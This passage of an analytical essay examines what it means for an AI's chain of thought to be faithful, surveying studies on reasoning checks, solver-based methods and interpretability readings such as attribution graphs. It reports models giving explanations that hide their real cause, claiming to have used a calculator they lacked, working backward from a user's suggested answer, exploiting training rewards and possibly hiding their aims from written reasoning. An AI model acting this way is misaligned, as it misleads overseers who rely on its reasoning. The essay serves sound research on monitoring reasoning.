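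Testing the faithfulness of reasoning therefore requires an experiment. A reader can settle whether a passage supports a statement by comparing the two, but an experimenter has to change a word or an internal value, see what happens to the answer, and then argue that the change had only the intended effect.

### Reasoning that is part of its own source

A chain of thought is part of the process that produces the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. If the source is that whole process, then the chain is part of its own source.

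If the source includes the chain of thought itself, the definition is useless, because every chain counts as faithful, even one that had no effect on the answer. Suppose the model working on the juggler problem writes "16 / 2 = 8". That equation is now part of the source, so the source supports it. To avoid this, we have to leave the chain's wording out of the source and ask how the model used the chain.

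Many researchers assume that a chain of thought both helps produce the answer and reports how the model produced it. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, using excerpts from each. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the chain being a true account of the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

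Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that text can do the first job without doing the second. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. The person might do several calculations in their head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that only they understand. Someone who later read the board would miss the calculations and could misunderstand the abbreviations. A language model is in a similar position because only the text so far carries information from one token to the next. Models do store some internal values to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text.

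Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from the ones before it:

$$C_5 = \sum_{i=0}^{4} C_i\, C_{4-i} = 1 \cdot 14 + 1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 14 \cdot 1 = 42$$

The program writes down each number and uses the list to calculate the next. It needs every number on the list to calculate 42, but hardly anyone would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of the calculation, because the list leaves out the multiplications and additions. A second program could add 10 to each number before writing it down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 again before each calculation. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers to be the ones used in the calculation would be wrong about every one.

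These examples show that a chain can be essential to an answer without describing how the model got it, but they don't show that real chains are usually misleading. The first program's list is incomplete, but 14 was an intermediate result. A model could use a code like the second program's, but that isn't evidence that models trained on ordinary English do. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and the models still answered correctly. Those studies better support their more careful claim, that the text isn't reliably a faithful explanation, than their flat statement that it isn't one.

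Some researchers argue nearly the opposite. In the argument Barez and colleagues describe, when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without intermediate steps, the chain is the computation in readable form. If so, the report couldn't differ from the process. But this would also require the model to use the words in their ordinary sense and to do nothing important between them. Barez and colleagues add that a model might use its chain on some tasks and produce one it doesn't use on others, so they want researchers to judge each task separately.

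### One refund, four explanations

The two notions give different verdicts in a made-up case where a shop uses a language model to decide on refunds. The prompt contains the shop's policy, which is to refund purchases within 30 days, and a remark that the manager favours a refund. The policy is binding, and the manager's preference shouldn't count. A customer wants to return a kettle, and the model approves the refund with one sentence of explanation.

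| Age of purchase | Explanation | What drove the answer | Does the policy support the explanation? | Does it name what drove the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | The purchase is within the 30-day limit. | The 30-day limit | Yes | Yes |
| 10 days | The purchase is within the 30-day limit. | The manager's preference | Yes | No |
| 40 days | The limit for electrical goods is 60 days. | The invented 60-day limit | No | Yes |
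| 40 days | The limit for electrical goods is 60 days. | The manager's preference | No | No |

If the source is the policy, both explanations for the 10-day-old kettle are faithful and both for the 40-day-old kettle are unfaithful. If the source is the process that produced the answer, an explanation is faithful when it gives the actual cause of the answer, whatever the kettle's age. The two definitions disagree in half of the cases.

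The two 10-day cases have the same prompt, the same explanation and the same answer. They differ only in what happened inside the model, so nobody could tell them apart by comparing the explanation with the policy. The shop's owner would have to experiment, for example by changing the purchase date to 40 days ago and checking whether the model now refuses, as it would if it followed the policy.

When the model relies on the invented 60-day limit, it may have learned it from other shops' policies during training. An explanation that cites this limit is false about the shop but accurate about the model. It is also the more useful of the two explanations for the 40-day-old kettle, because the owner can correct the mistake by stating in the prompt that there are no exceptions. This explanation would have failed the July 2025 definition by Barez and colleagues because its reasoning is unsound.

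The rules based on correctness do worse. Xu and colleagues' labels would count both 10-day cases as faithful, including the one where the model followed the manager. The rule from the QUIRE study would count all four cases as faithful, since the reasoning and answer are both right for the 10-day-old kettle and both wrong for the 40-day-old one.

Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that make sense of the answer, not a trace of the mechanism. People don't report the activity of their neurons when they explain themselves, so it seems unfair to expect the equivalent from a language model. If Choi is right, premise 2 is wrong about the source, and "the purchase is within the 30-day limit" is a good explanation even if the model was following the manager.

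A justification may be all the customer wants, but the shop's owner wants to know whether the model applies the policy, and for that the owner needs the model's actual reason. "I approved it because the manager wanted me to" is an ordinary reason, expressed in the same terms as the policy, and it is either true of the model or not. It doesn't trace the mechanism. Choi's choice between mechanism and justification leaves out this kind of explanation.

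Barez and colleagues also think it is fair to expect more of models than of people. In important matters, investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often use chains of thought without checking them this way. Training can teach a model, even by accident, to hide its aims from its written reasoning, which doesn't normally happen to people. Researchers may also freely examine a model's internals, which they have no right to do to a person.

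### Candidates for the source

The refund example treated the policy as the source, but the prompt contains more than the policy. Suppose the model writes, "The purchase is 40 days old, so the policy doesn't allow a refund, but the manager wants one." The policy doesn't support the part about the manager, but the prompt as a whole does. Three things could reasonably count as the source.

The prompt is the easiest source to use because the "according to" test applies to it unchanged, but it doesn't show which of its parts the model used. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The correct answer is 30 cm, but the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The prompt supports that step word for word, yet the reader can't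 tell that the number was copied rather than calculated.

Another candidate for the source of a given step is everything before it. In a chain of steps $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the source for $c_k$ is then the question $x$ and the earlier steps $c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}$. This suits the equation in Huang and colleagues' survey, because $2x = 8$ doesn't support $x = 3$. A reader can check this kind of support, at least for short chains. But it measures whether the argument holds together, and a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

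The last candidate is the model's internal computation, which is closest to what premise 2 refers to. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between the model's changing internal states and the reasoning it writes. This approach requires a way to interpret those states, which raises the problem of rival descriptions.

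Another approach does not look for a source at all. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the written reasoning. If the model can also use information from the prompt to reach the answer without going through the reasoning, the reasoning is unfaithful, however well the prompt supports it.

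## Taking the question and the earlier steps as the source

The easiest way to apply the older definition to a chain of thought is to treat the chain as an argument. The source for each step is then the question, any documents in the prompt and the earlier steps. A separate check tests whether the chain supports the answer $y$.

Suppose rolls come in bags of 6, and Mia buys 4 bags and eats 3 rolls. A model has to work out how many are left and invents a fact along the way.

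| Part | Text | Does the question alone support it? | Do the question and the earlier steps support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 4 bags of 6 make 24 rolls. | Yes | Yes |
| $c_2$ | Mia gives 5 rolls to her brother. | No | No |
| $c_3$ | 24 − 5 − 3 = 16, so 16 rolls are left. | No | Yes |
| $y$ | 16 | No | Yes |

The correct answer is 21. The calculation in $c_3$ follows from the earlier steps, but it relies on the invented gift. If the earlier steps count as part of the source, only $c_2$ fails, so the mistake is easy to find. But someone who checked only the end of the chain would accept 16.

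When support means strict entailment, the question itself supports the answer if every step passes and the answer follows from the chain. The question entails $c_1$, so including $c_1$ in the source adds nothing new, and the same goes for each later step. If support only means that a reader would be 95% confident in each step, an error becomes more likely as the chain gets longer. With independent errors, ten such steps are all right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

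### How to check a step

Researchers check steps with the same tools they use for summaries, mainly entailment classifiers and language models as judges. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses a classifier to look for contradictions between steps, instead of assuming that the chain is a faithful record. Checking for contradictions is a weak test of support, because the unsupported step about Mia's gift to her brother contradicts nothing and would pass.

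The judge models in *C2-Faith* (2026) apply a stricter test to mathematical solutions. A step passes only if it is a direct logical consequence of the previous steps, the information needed to derive it is present, and the reasoning is valid. In the instructions, a passing step "causally follows" and a failing step is "unfaithful". But all three criteria are about logic, and a judge that is given only the text can't observe what caused a step.

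*FaithRL* (2026) checks reasoning against a prepared list of evidence. A language model makes the list by turning small questions with known answers into sentences, such as "Freddie Mercury died in 1991." The check doesn't use outside knowledge about the world, so a true statement fails if the evidence doesn't support it.

Process reward models grade each reasoning step during training. Wang and colleagues describe a version with six specialized graders for faults such as fabrication and inconsistency with the context. In mathematics, a correct step usually follows from the problem, but in text a step can more easily be correct without being supported by the input. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is correct, but a report on wind energy doesn't support it.

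A chain can pass every check and still be worthless if the source contradicts itself. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on logic problems, some of which had contradictory premises. Models trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason almost always missed the contradiction and derived an answer through a valid-looking chain. Reasoning models noticed it more often, but not reliably. Some premises can support every step of such a chain while others support a conflicting conclusion.

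### Reasoning that departs from the documents

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, distinguish "context faithfulness" from "process faithfulness". A step is context-faithful if the supplied documents support everything it adds, either directly or through valid deduction. Mia's last calculation would fail this test along with the invented gift, because the deduction has to rest entirely on the documents. Process faithfulness is their name for reasoning faithfulness.

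Pham and colleagues had ten models answer questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, as well as questions from logical reasoning exams. Three judge models then labelled the steps of about 160,000 chains. For the test set, they chose 437 chains on which the judges disagreed and had people label all 2,044 steps. The annotators agreed well on which steps were unfaithful to the context (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

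In the test set, 44% and 49% of steps from the two Wikipedia datasets failed, compared with about 30% from the two exam datasets. The test set consists of disputed chains, so these error rates are not typical. Of the chains with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

This doesn't show that the models answered without using their chains. On the Wikipedia questions, the largest error category includes outside knowledge as well as fabrication. A model can recall a true fact that isn't in the passage, include it in the chain and use it to reach the right answer. The passage doesn't support that step, but the chain may still accurately record how the model reached its answer.

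Search agents, which look up documents while they reason, allow a more detailed check. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent's thoughts justified its searches, whether its next thoughts made proper use of the results, and whether its last thoughts supported the answer. One agent, Search-R1, was trained with rewards for correct answers alone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, a judge model found that 82% of its searches were justified, but only 56% of its thoughts after a search made proper use of the results.

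Support for the answer was 77% if the answer only had to appear in the last block of thoughts, but 46% if a classifier had to classify it as entailed by those thoughts. Zhou and colleagues chose the first test, a word match, because the classifier often rejected short answers that did fit the reasoning. A name or date is a claim only when combined with the question, so this is the same problem that explicatures solve for chatbot replies.

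A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting answered 43.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 43.3% without the reward. But its score for using the search results fell from 56% to 24%. When Zhou and colleagues read some of its output, they found that the agent often searched again without discussing the documents it had retrieved. So a low score can mean that the agent wrote nothing about the documents, rather than that it misread them. It may still have used them to produce its answer.

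Training can improve support. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a model with 1.7 billion parameters only for correct answers, its accuracy score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its average step score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. When they also rewarded supported steps, the accuracy score was 40.1 and the step score was 74.6. The gains in step scores were much smaller for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judge that produced these step scores had also helped label the data for the extra reward, so part of the improvement may reflect how that judge tends to score steps. A judge from another model family gave similar results, but a model related to that second judge had also helped with the labels.

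Zhou and colleagues rewarded Search-R1 during training for using its search results. Over seven datasets, this raised its average score for using them from 0.61 to 0.70 and its average accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start instead of phasing it in, the score reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the model had learned to exploit the reward.

### Answers that don't follow from the reasoning

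An answer can also fail to follow from a chain of thought that seems to lead to it. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) give the example of John, who has 13 Lego sets and sells them for $15 each. He buys 8 video games for $20 each and has $5 left, and the model is asked how many sets he still has. The games cost $160, so he must have had $165, which means he sold 11 sets and has 2 left. The model calculates that 13 sets bring in $195 and the games cost $160, adds $5 to the $195 to get $200, and answers 0.

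Lyu and colleagues call this output unfaithful because the answer doesn't follow from the chain, but that is debatable. The calculations about money don't lead to 0, but an earlier sentence in the chain assumes that John sold all 13 sets, which would leave him with none. Whether an answer contradicts its chain can therefore depend on how one reads the chain.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, measured such mismatches in models that answer questions about images. They define the inconsistency rate as

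$$IR = \frac{N_{\text{incons}}}{N_{\text{valid}}}$$

where $N_{\text{valid}}$ is the number of responses that a judge could evaluate and $N_{\text{incons}}$ is the number in which the reasoning either reached a different conclusion or reached none. GPT-5 was the judge. The researchers trained four small Qwen models with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, and collected about 719,000 responses from different stages of training. The mismatches persisted throughout and often became more frequent.

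After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had inconsistency rates of 8% to 16% on five benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-2B had a rate of 100% on one set of visual puzzles, although it solved 51% of them. Reasoning with no conclusion also counts as inconsistent, and the smallest models may write little of substance, so the 100% rate doesn't mean every answer contradicted its reasoning.

If the reasoning concludes A and the answer is B, the reasoning can't fully explain the answer. This is one of the few cases where the text alone is evidence about the process. Cao and colleagues found that the answer was right more often than the reasoning, which suggests that the models had another way to reach the answer. If the models had only miscopied their conclusions, the reasoning should have been right more often. Part of this result may come from chains with no conclusion, which can't be counted as right.

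Cao and colleagues then added a reward for consistency. The rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell to between 2.5% and 8.3%, and its accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4 points. But a model can earn this reward either by deriving its answer from its reasoning or by getting the answer some other way and writing reasoning that ends with the same answer. The second would remove the visible inconsistency without making the chain a better record of how the model got its answer.

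A chain can also give reasons to doubt its answer without reaching a different one. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave models questions that lacked information needed for a solution, as Mia's question would if it didn't say how many rolls were in a bag. Most of the reasoning models wrote early in their chains that the question might be unsolvable, but they seldom kept to that view and declined to answer. Checking each step against the question and the earlier steps should catch a number that neither supports.

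### Letting a program compute the answer

Lyu and colleagues also proposed a way to guarantee that the answer follows from the chain, which they call Faithful CoT. A language model translates the question into a program, with comments in ordinary English, and other software runs the program to get the answer. In one of their examples, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and Rob takes 2 hours. The program comes down to three lines:

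```
rob = 2 * 60
royce = rob * 2 + 40
answer = royce
```

A Python interpreter runs this and returns 280 minutes. With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model mixed up hours and minutes and answered 120. The method also works with other solvers, such as planning software for household robots and a set of rules for family relationships.

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model produces the answer with probability $P_M(y \mid x, c)$, so it can draw on the question again and ignore the chain. In Faithful CoT, the language model produces only $c$, and the solver does the rest:

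$$c \sim P_M(c \mid x), \qquad y = \text{solve}(c)$$

The question can affect the answer only through the program, so even a wrong program accurately describes how the system got from $c$ to $y$.

With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, Faithful CoT solved 72.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend heavily on general knowledge, it scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chain of thought.

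The guarantee doesn't cover why the model wrote that particular program, a stage that Lyu and colleagues acknowledge "is still opaque". A program containing only the line `answer = 280` would satisfy the guarantee without explaining anything. Or suppose the model writes a program with `limit = 60` for the 40-day-old kettle, although the shop refunds purchases only within 30 days. The program accurately shows that the 60-day limit produced the refund, but not whether the model misread the shop's policy or chose the number because the manager wanted a refund.

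On most GSM8K problems, Codex is unlikely to have decided on an answer first and written a program to fit it, because it usually couldn't find the answer without running the program. It solved only 19.6% of the problems when it had to answer directly. When Lyu and colleagues had it write the program and then predict the result without the solver, its accuracy fell by 50.8 points. This is less reassuring for stronger models, which can solve such problems without a program.

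The guarantee also covers only the code that the solver runs, not the comments. Lyu and colleagues didn't force the comments to agree with the code, so a comment could give the refund limit as 30 days above a line that sets it to 60. Removing all the comments made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets they tested.

*Logic-LM* (2023) divides the work in the same way for logic problems, but describes the reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". Lyu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't need this condition, because a program can mistranslate the question and still be the true source of the answer. The condition makes sense if "faithful" means that the reasoning is consistent with the original problem, a meaning closer to input faithfulness.

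Translation is also a practical weakness of methods that use a solver. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), they were less accurate than ordinary chain of thought. With a small Qwen model, the most common translation errors were stray symbols and relations with the wrong number of terms, as if "is taller than" applied to one person in one line and two in the next.

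### When "faithful" means correct

Some researchers go further and use correctness as the test of faithfulness. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, which introduced QUIRE, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) call a chain unfaithful if it is wrong but the answer is right, or the reverse. They checked 50 outputs of Llama 3.1 8B by hand on each of six datasets. The chain was wrong and the answer right in 17 of the 50 outputs on ProntoQA and 7 of the 50 on ProofWriter, both sets of logic problems. None of the other four datasets had more than 2 mismatches of either kind.

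Their rule is reasonable because when the chain is wrong and the answer is right, the answer may have come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues estimated how much each part of the text contributed to the answer and found that these chains contributed less than correct ones did. They attribute this to the model taking facts from the question that the chain had left out.

But a wrong chain can also lead to a right answer, especially when there are only two options. In one Faithful CoT example, the question was whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, and the model's chain included the claim that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. The solver returned "True", which is correct. Under Li and colleagues' rule, this chain is unfaithful, even though the solver computed the answer from it. When Faithful CoT answered StrategyQA questions correctly, human raters found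 only 66.7% of the chains completely correct.

Researchers can make the same mistake when interpreting results. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* reports that models with an ordinary chain of thought often failed to answer "Uncertain" when they should have. It describes this as consistent with the concern that the models' text doesn't represent their internal reasoning. But a model that reasoned badly and recorded its reasoning accurately would make the same errors.

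Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this objection explicitly in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*. Two experts labelled reasoning chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful, and judged this separately from whether the answers were correct.

| | Chain labelled faithful | Chain labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Someone who took a correct answer as a sign of faithfulness would disagree with the experts on 374 of the 1,183 chains (32%). Shen and colleagues also compared judge models that looked for errors in individual steps with judge models that assessed whether the whole chain seemed faithful. The whole-chain judges agreed better with the experts in 14 of 16 comparisons.

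These labels have a weakness too, because the experts saw only the text and looked for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and selective explanations. More than half of the chains labelled unfaithful fell into a category defined by steps lacking a genuine connection to the question or the answer. That is close to a lack of support, so the benchmark partly measures the quality of the argument again. The experts' high agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that they identified what the models did.

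A newer annotation prompt, in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026), tells a language model to judge whether each sentence in another model's reasoning chain accurately reflects that model's internal reasoning. The prompt gives the judge the question, the correct answer and the chain, but nothing from inside the other model. The judge may answer "uncertain" if the text isn't enough to decide. A careful judge would have to do so most of the time, because the text hardly ever is enough.

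### A sound argument from an unknown process

Some definitions combine the two properties. *ReFIne* (2025) requires a faithful chain to reflect the actual process behind the answer, and also requires each step to rest on information the chain has stated. A developer may well want both, but a single label doesn't show which one is missing. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain faithful if it represents the model's decision process, and treats validity separately. Step-by-step checks measure the quality of the written argument, so "valid" is a better word than "faithful" for a chain that passes them.

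For many purposes, a good argument is enough. Suppose one model solves Mia's problem by multiplying 4 by 6 and subtracting 3, while another remembers the answer, 21, from training. Both write the same two correct lines. Someone who only wants to know how many rolls are left can check those lines without knowing which model wrote them. But someone who wants to know whether the model can handle 7 bags needs to know which model it is, and the step scores can't tell them apart because they are the same for both.

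## Taking the model's internal computation as the source

One of the two models that solve Mia's problem multiplies and subtracts, and the other remembers the answer. To tell them apart, we could look inside them. Suppose researchers could translate a model's internal activity into statements, such as "4 times 6 is 24". We could then check written reasoning against those statements, as we check a summary against an article. Write $R$ for the process behind the answer, as before, and $I(R)$ for the statements, which we can call a reading of the process:

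$$e \text{ is faithful} \iff I(R) \text{ supports } s \text{ for every statement } s \text{ in } e$$

This brings back the "according to" test, provided that researchers can get $I(R)$ from $R$.

Some questions about explanations seem to need this kind of evidence. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, submit data to a system that rejected every submission. With each action, the models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7. After they used a tool described as resetting their internal state, the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although the tool did nothing and the task stayed impossible. As Szeider notes, the ratings may have been inaccurate, or they may have accurately tracked an internal state that the tool's description had changed.

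### How researchers read a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, using the hidden states from the layer before. Researchers have several ways to turn hidden states into words.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. For example, researchers could collect the hidden states a model produces as it processes thousands of movie reviews, then train a probe to tell the positive reviews from the negative ones. If the probe works on new reviews, the hidden states contain information about whether a review is positive or negative.

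A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features seem to correspond to concepts. People, or another language model, label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.

Selfie uses a model to interpret its own hidden states. Researchers insert a hidden state into a new prompt in place of a word, and the model writes a description of that state.

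An attribution graph shows how features affect each other and the next word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a "replacement model" with 30 million features to imitate part of the network, traced which features contributed to which, and grouped related features by hand.

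| Method | What it gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a chosen piece of information is there | The network encodes it in a simple way, and uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active concepts | Concepts correspond to features, and the labels are right |
| Selfie | A description in ordinary language | The description conveys only what is in the hidden state |
| Attribution graph | The steps from prompt to output | The replacement model works in the same way as the original |

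### How Claude adds 36 and 59

According to its attribution graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two pathways at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer. Its feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

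Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in a chat and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They made a graph for the 95 in this chat too, and it contained the same features.

We can judge the reply against the graph as an annotator would judge a summary against its source. The graph partly supports the statement about the ones, because the model uses a memorized result for 6 and 9, though that result is a last digit of 5 rather than a total of 15. The graph doesn't support the statements about carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model uses an estimate near 92 instead of those steps. So the reply describes a valid method for adding 36 and 59, but it is mostly wrong about the method this model used.

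Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a less technical account of the same research, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples, so it develops its own methods.

Judgments about carrying are less certain here than for a summary. An annotator can read a whole article to check whether it mentions a date, but nobody can check a whole network this way. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even the successful graphs show only a small fraction of the mechanism. A carrying step could therefore exist in a part of the network that the graph misses.

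### Tracing a chain of thought

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on reasoning that comes before an answer. When the model had to compute the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did use the square root of 64, so this chain of thought was faithful.

The model can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. When a problem required that value, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

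In another version, the prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The graph showed that it had actually worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

If this reading is right, changing the suggested answer should change the "cosine". The researchers tried several suggested answers, and each time the chain of thought ended at the suggested one. On the square root problem, the model always reached the correct result, whichever answer the researchers suggested. However, these problems were artificial, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find.

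### Comparing explanations with hidden states

An attribution graph takes a lot of work, so other researchers have tried to automate the comparison. In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) used questions with a single intermediate step. In one example, the model must complete the sentence "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is". The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate step is the director, Ingmar Bergman.

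They tested two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. After each model answered, they asked it for a short justification, and another model extracted the link, such as Bergman, from that justification. They then used Selfie to describe the hidden state at the end of the film's title in each of seven layers. They counted the justification as faithful if at least one of the seven descriptions contained the same link.

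By this test, only 22.8% of the smaller model's explanations and 23.6% of the larger model's were faithful. For correct answers, Bhan and colleagues distinguish five cases.

| Their name for the model | Link in the explanation | Link in the hidden states | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable oracle | Right | The same | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| Biased | Wrong | The same | 6.5% | 0.7% |
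| Explainer parrot | Right | Not found | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| Deceptive | Wrong | The right one | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut learning | Wrong | Neither this nor the right one | 8.7% | 34.4% |

By their definitions, every correct answer belongs to exactly one case, so each column should add up to 100%. The columns add up to 71.8% and 104.0%. The figures must therefore contain a mistake or omission, so the classification is more useful than the percentages.

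An "explainer parrot" gives Bergman as the link although Selfie didn't find him. Bhan and colleagues take this to suggest that the model repeats the expected explanation once it has the answer. But Selfie may have missed him. It found the right link for only 23.3% of the questions the smaller model answered correctly and 28.6% of those the larger model answered correctly. An explanation with the right link can pass only if Selfie finds that link, so a weak interpreter would also produce low scores. Bhan and colleagues warn that they may have examined too little of the network.

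Selfie could also report information that the model didn't use. Given the hidden state for *Persona*, the model might add "directed by Ingmar Bergman" from its general knowledge while it writes the description, which would be an extrinsic hallucination. Even if the hidden state does contain the director's name, the model may have reached Sweden without using it. Bhan and colleagues accept that they are measuring a kind of self-consistency, and that their method can't fully capture the model's reasoning.

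Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a model used the intermediate step, Texas, when answering a similar question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model used Texas. But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" therefore accurately describes one of at least two routes to the answer.

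### Do the answer and the reasoning share concepts?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, included an intervention in their measure of faithfulness. They had a model answer each question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought. A sparse autoencoder then listed the features that were active at the point of the answer in each run. They removed the features that the two lists shared from the direct run and measured how much less likely the answer became. If $h$ is the hidden state in the direct run and $h'$ is the same state without the shared features, the measure is

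$$\Delta p = P(y \mid h) - P(y \mid h')$$

For example, if the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.6. Wang and colleagues interpret a high value as evidence that the chain is faithful, because the concepts it shares with the direct answer help cause that answer.

The experiments covered five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. The results were similar with a dictionary four times as large, so they are less likely to depend on one particular autoencoder, though every version assumes that features are the right units.

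The similarity of the features in the two runs was, by itself, a poor predictor of the effect of removing the shared ones. When the features were more similar than usual, the effect was above the median 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. This is a problem for any method that, like Bhan and colleagues', only checks whether an explanation and a hidden state have the same content.

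But $\Delta p$ depends on the chain only through the chain's effect on the hidden state at the answer, and doesn't take its wording into account. If a model wrote a few lines about the weather and then answered the question as it would have without them, the two runs could share many important features, and $\Delta p$ could be high.

The measure can also be too low. Suppose a model remembers 21 when it answers Mia's question directly, but multiplies and subtracts when it writes out its reasoning. The chain accurately describes the run it belongs to, but the two runs may have little in common. Wang and colleagues also included only questions to which both runs gave the same answer, to separate faithfulness from gains in accuracy. This excludes cases where the chain changed the answer.

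They compared features with the text in a few case studies. For a question about Chinese folk art, the shared features in one layer included one for exam-style text translated from Chinese into English, but the chain doesn't mention this. They conclude that models don't always put causally important concepts into words. However, they removed all the shared features in a layer at once, so the experiment doesn't show which ones were important.

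### Reasoning without text

Some models are designed to do more of their reasoning in hidden states, which is called latent reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which work this way. For each new token, an ordinary model sends the text through its layers once, while Ouro sends it through the same layers four times so that it can refine its hidden states before writing the token.

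Zhu and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token after every round, so they can decode a provisional answer from each round. They regard this text as a readout of the hidden state. In their view, the sequence of hidden states causes the final answer, and any text is optional.

"Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models" calls a thinking process faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally linked to the answer. To test for a causal link, the researchers asked Ouro whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Its answers after the second round matched those after the third in 55.1% of cases and those after the fourth in only 36.1%. The researchers see these changes as a sign that later rounds help determine the answer. For comparison, they used a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning. The probe predicted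 that model's eventual answers almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance), and they concluded that the model's thinking hardly affected those answers.

Neither result is conclusive. An answer can be predictable and still depend on the steps. For example, a model that reliably works out Mia's problem will predictably answer 21, but it still needs the steps to get there. The Quora task has only two possible answers, so answers chosen by coin toss would agree about half the time. The low agreement shows that later rounds often reverse the answer, but not that they do so for a reason. Zhu and colleagues say they used these patterns as a substitute because they couldn't manipulate the latent process.

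It is also unclear what "faithful" means here. If the hidden states count as the explanation, no latent process could be unfaithful, just as no chain of thought could be if it were part of its own source. If the decoded text is the explanation, it can be unfaithful like any other text. Zhu and colleagues argue that the decoded text is a faithful snapshot because training directly shapes each hidden state to predict text. But that training rewards the model for predicting the next token, not for describing how it arrived at its prediction. A decoded "True" after the second round may accurately report the provisional answer, but it doesn't explain it.

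A model that reasons only in hidden states produces no account of its reasoning, so there is none that could be false. Anyone who wants an account has to interpret the hidden states.

### Who checks the reading?

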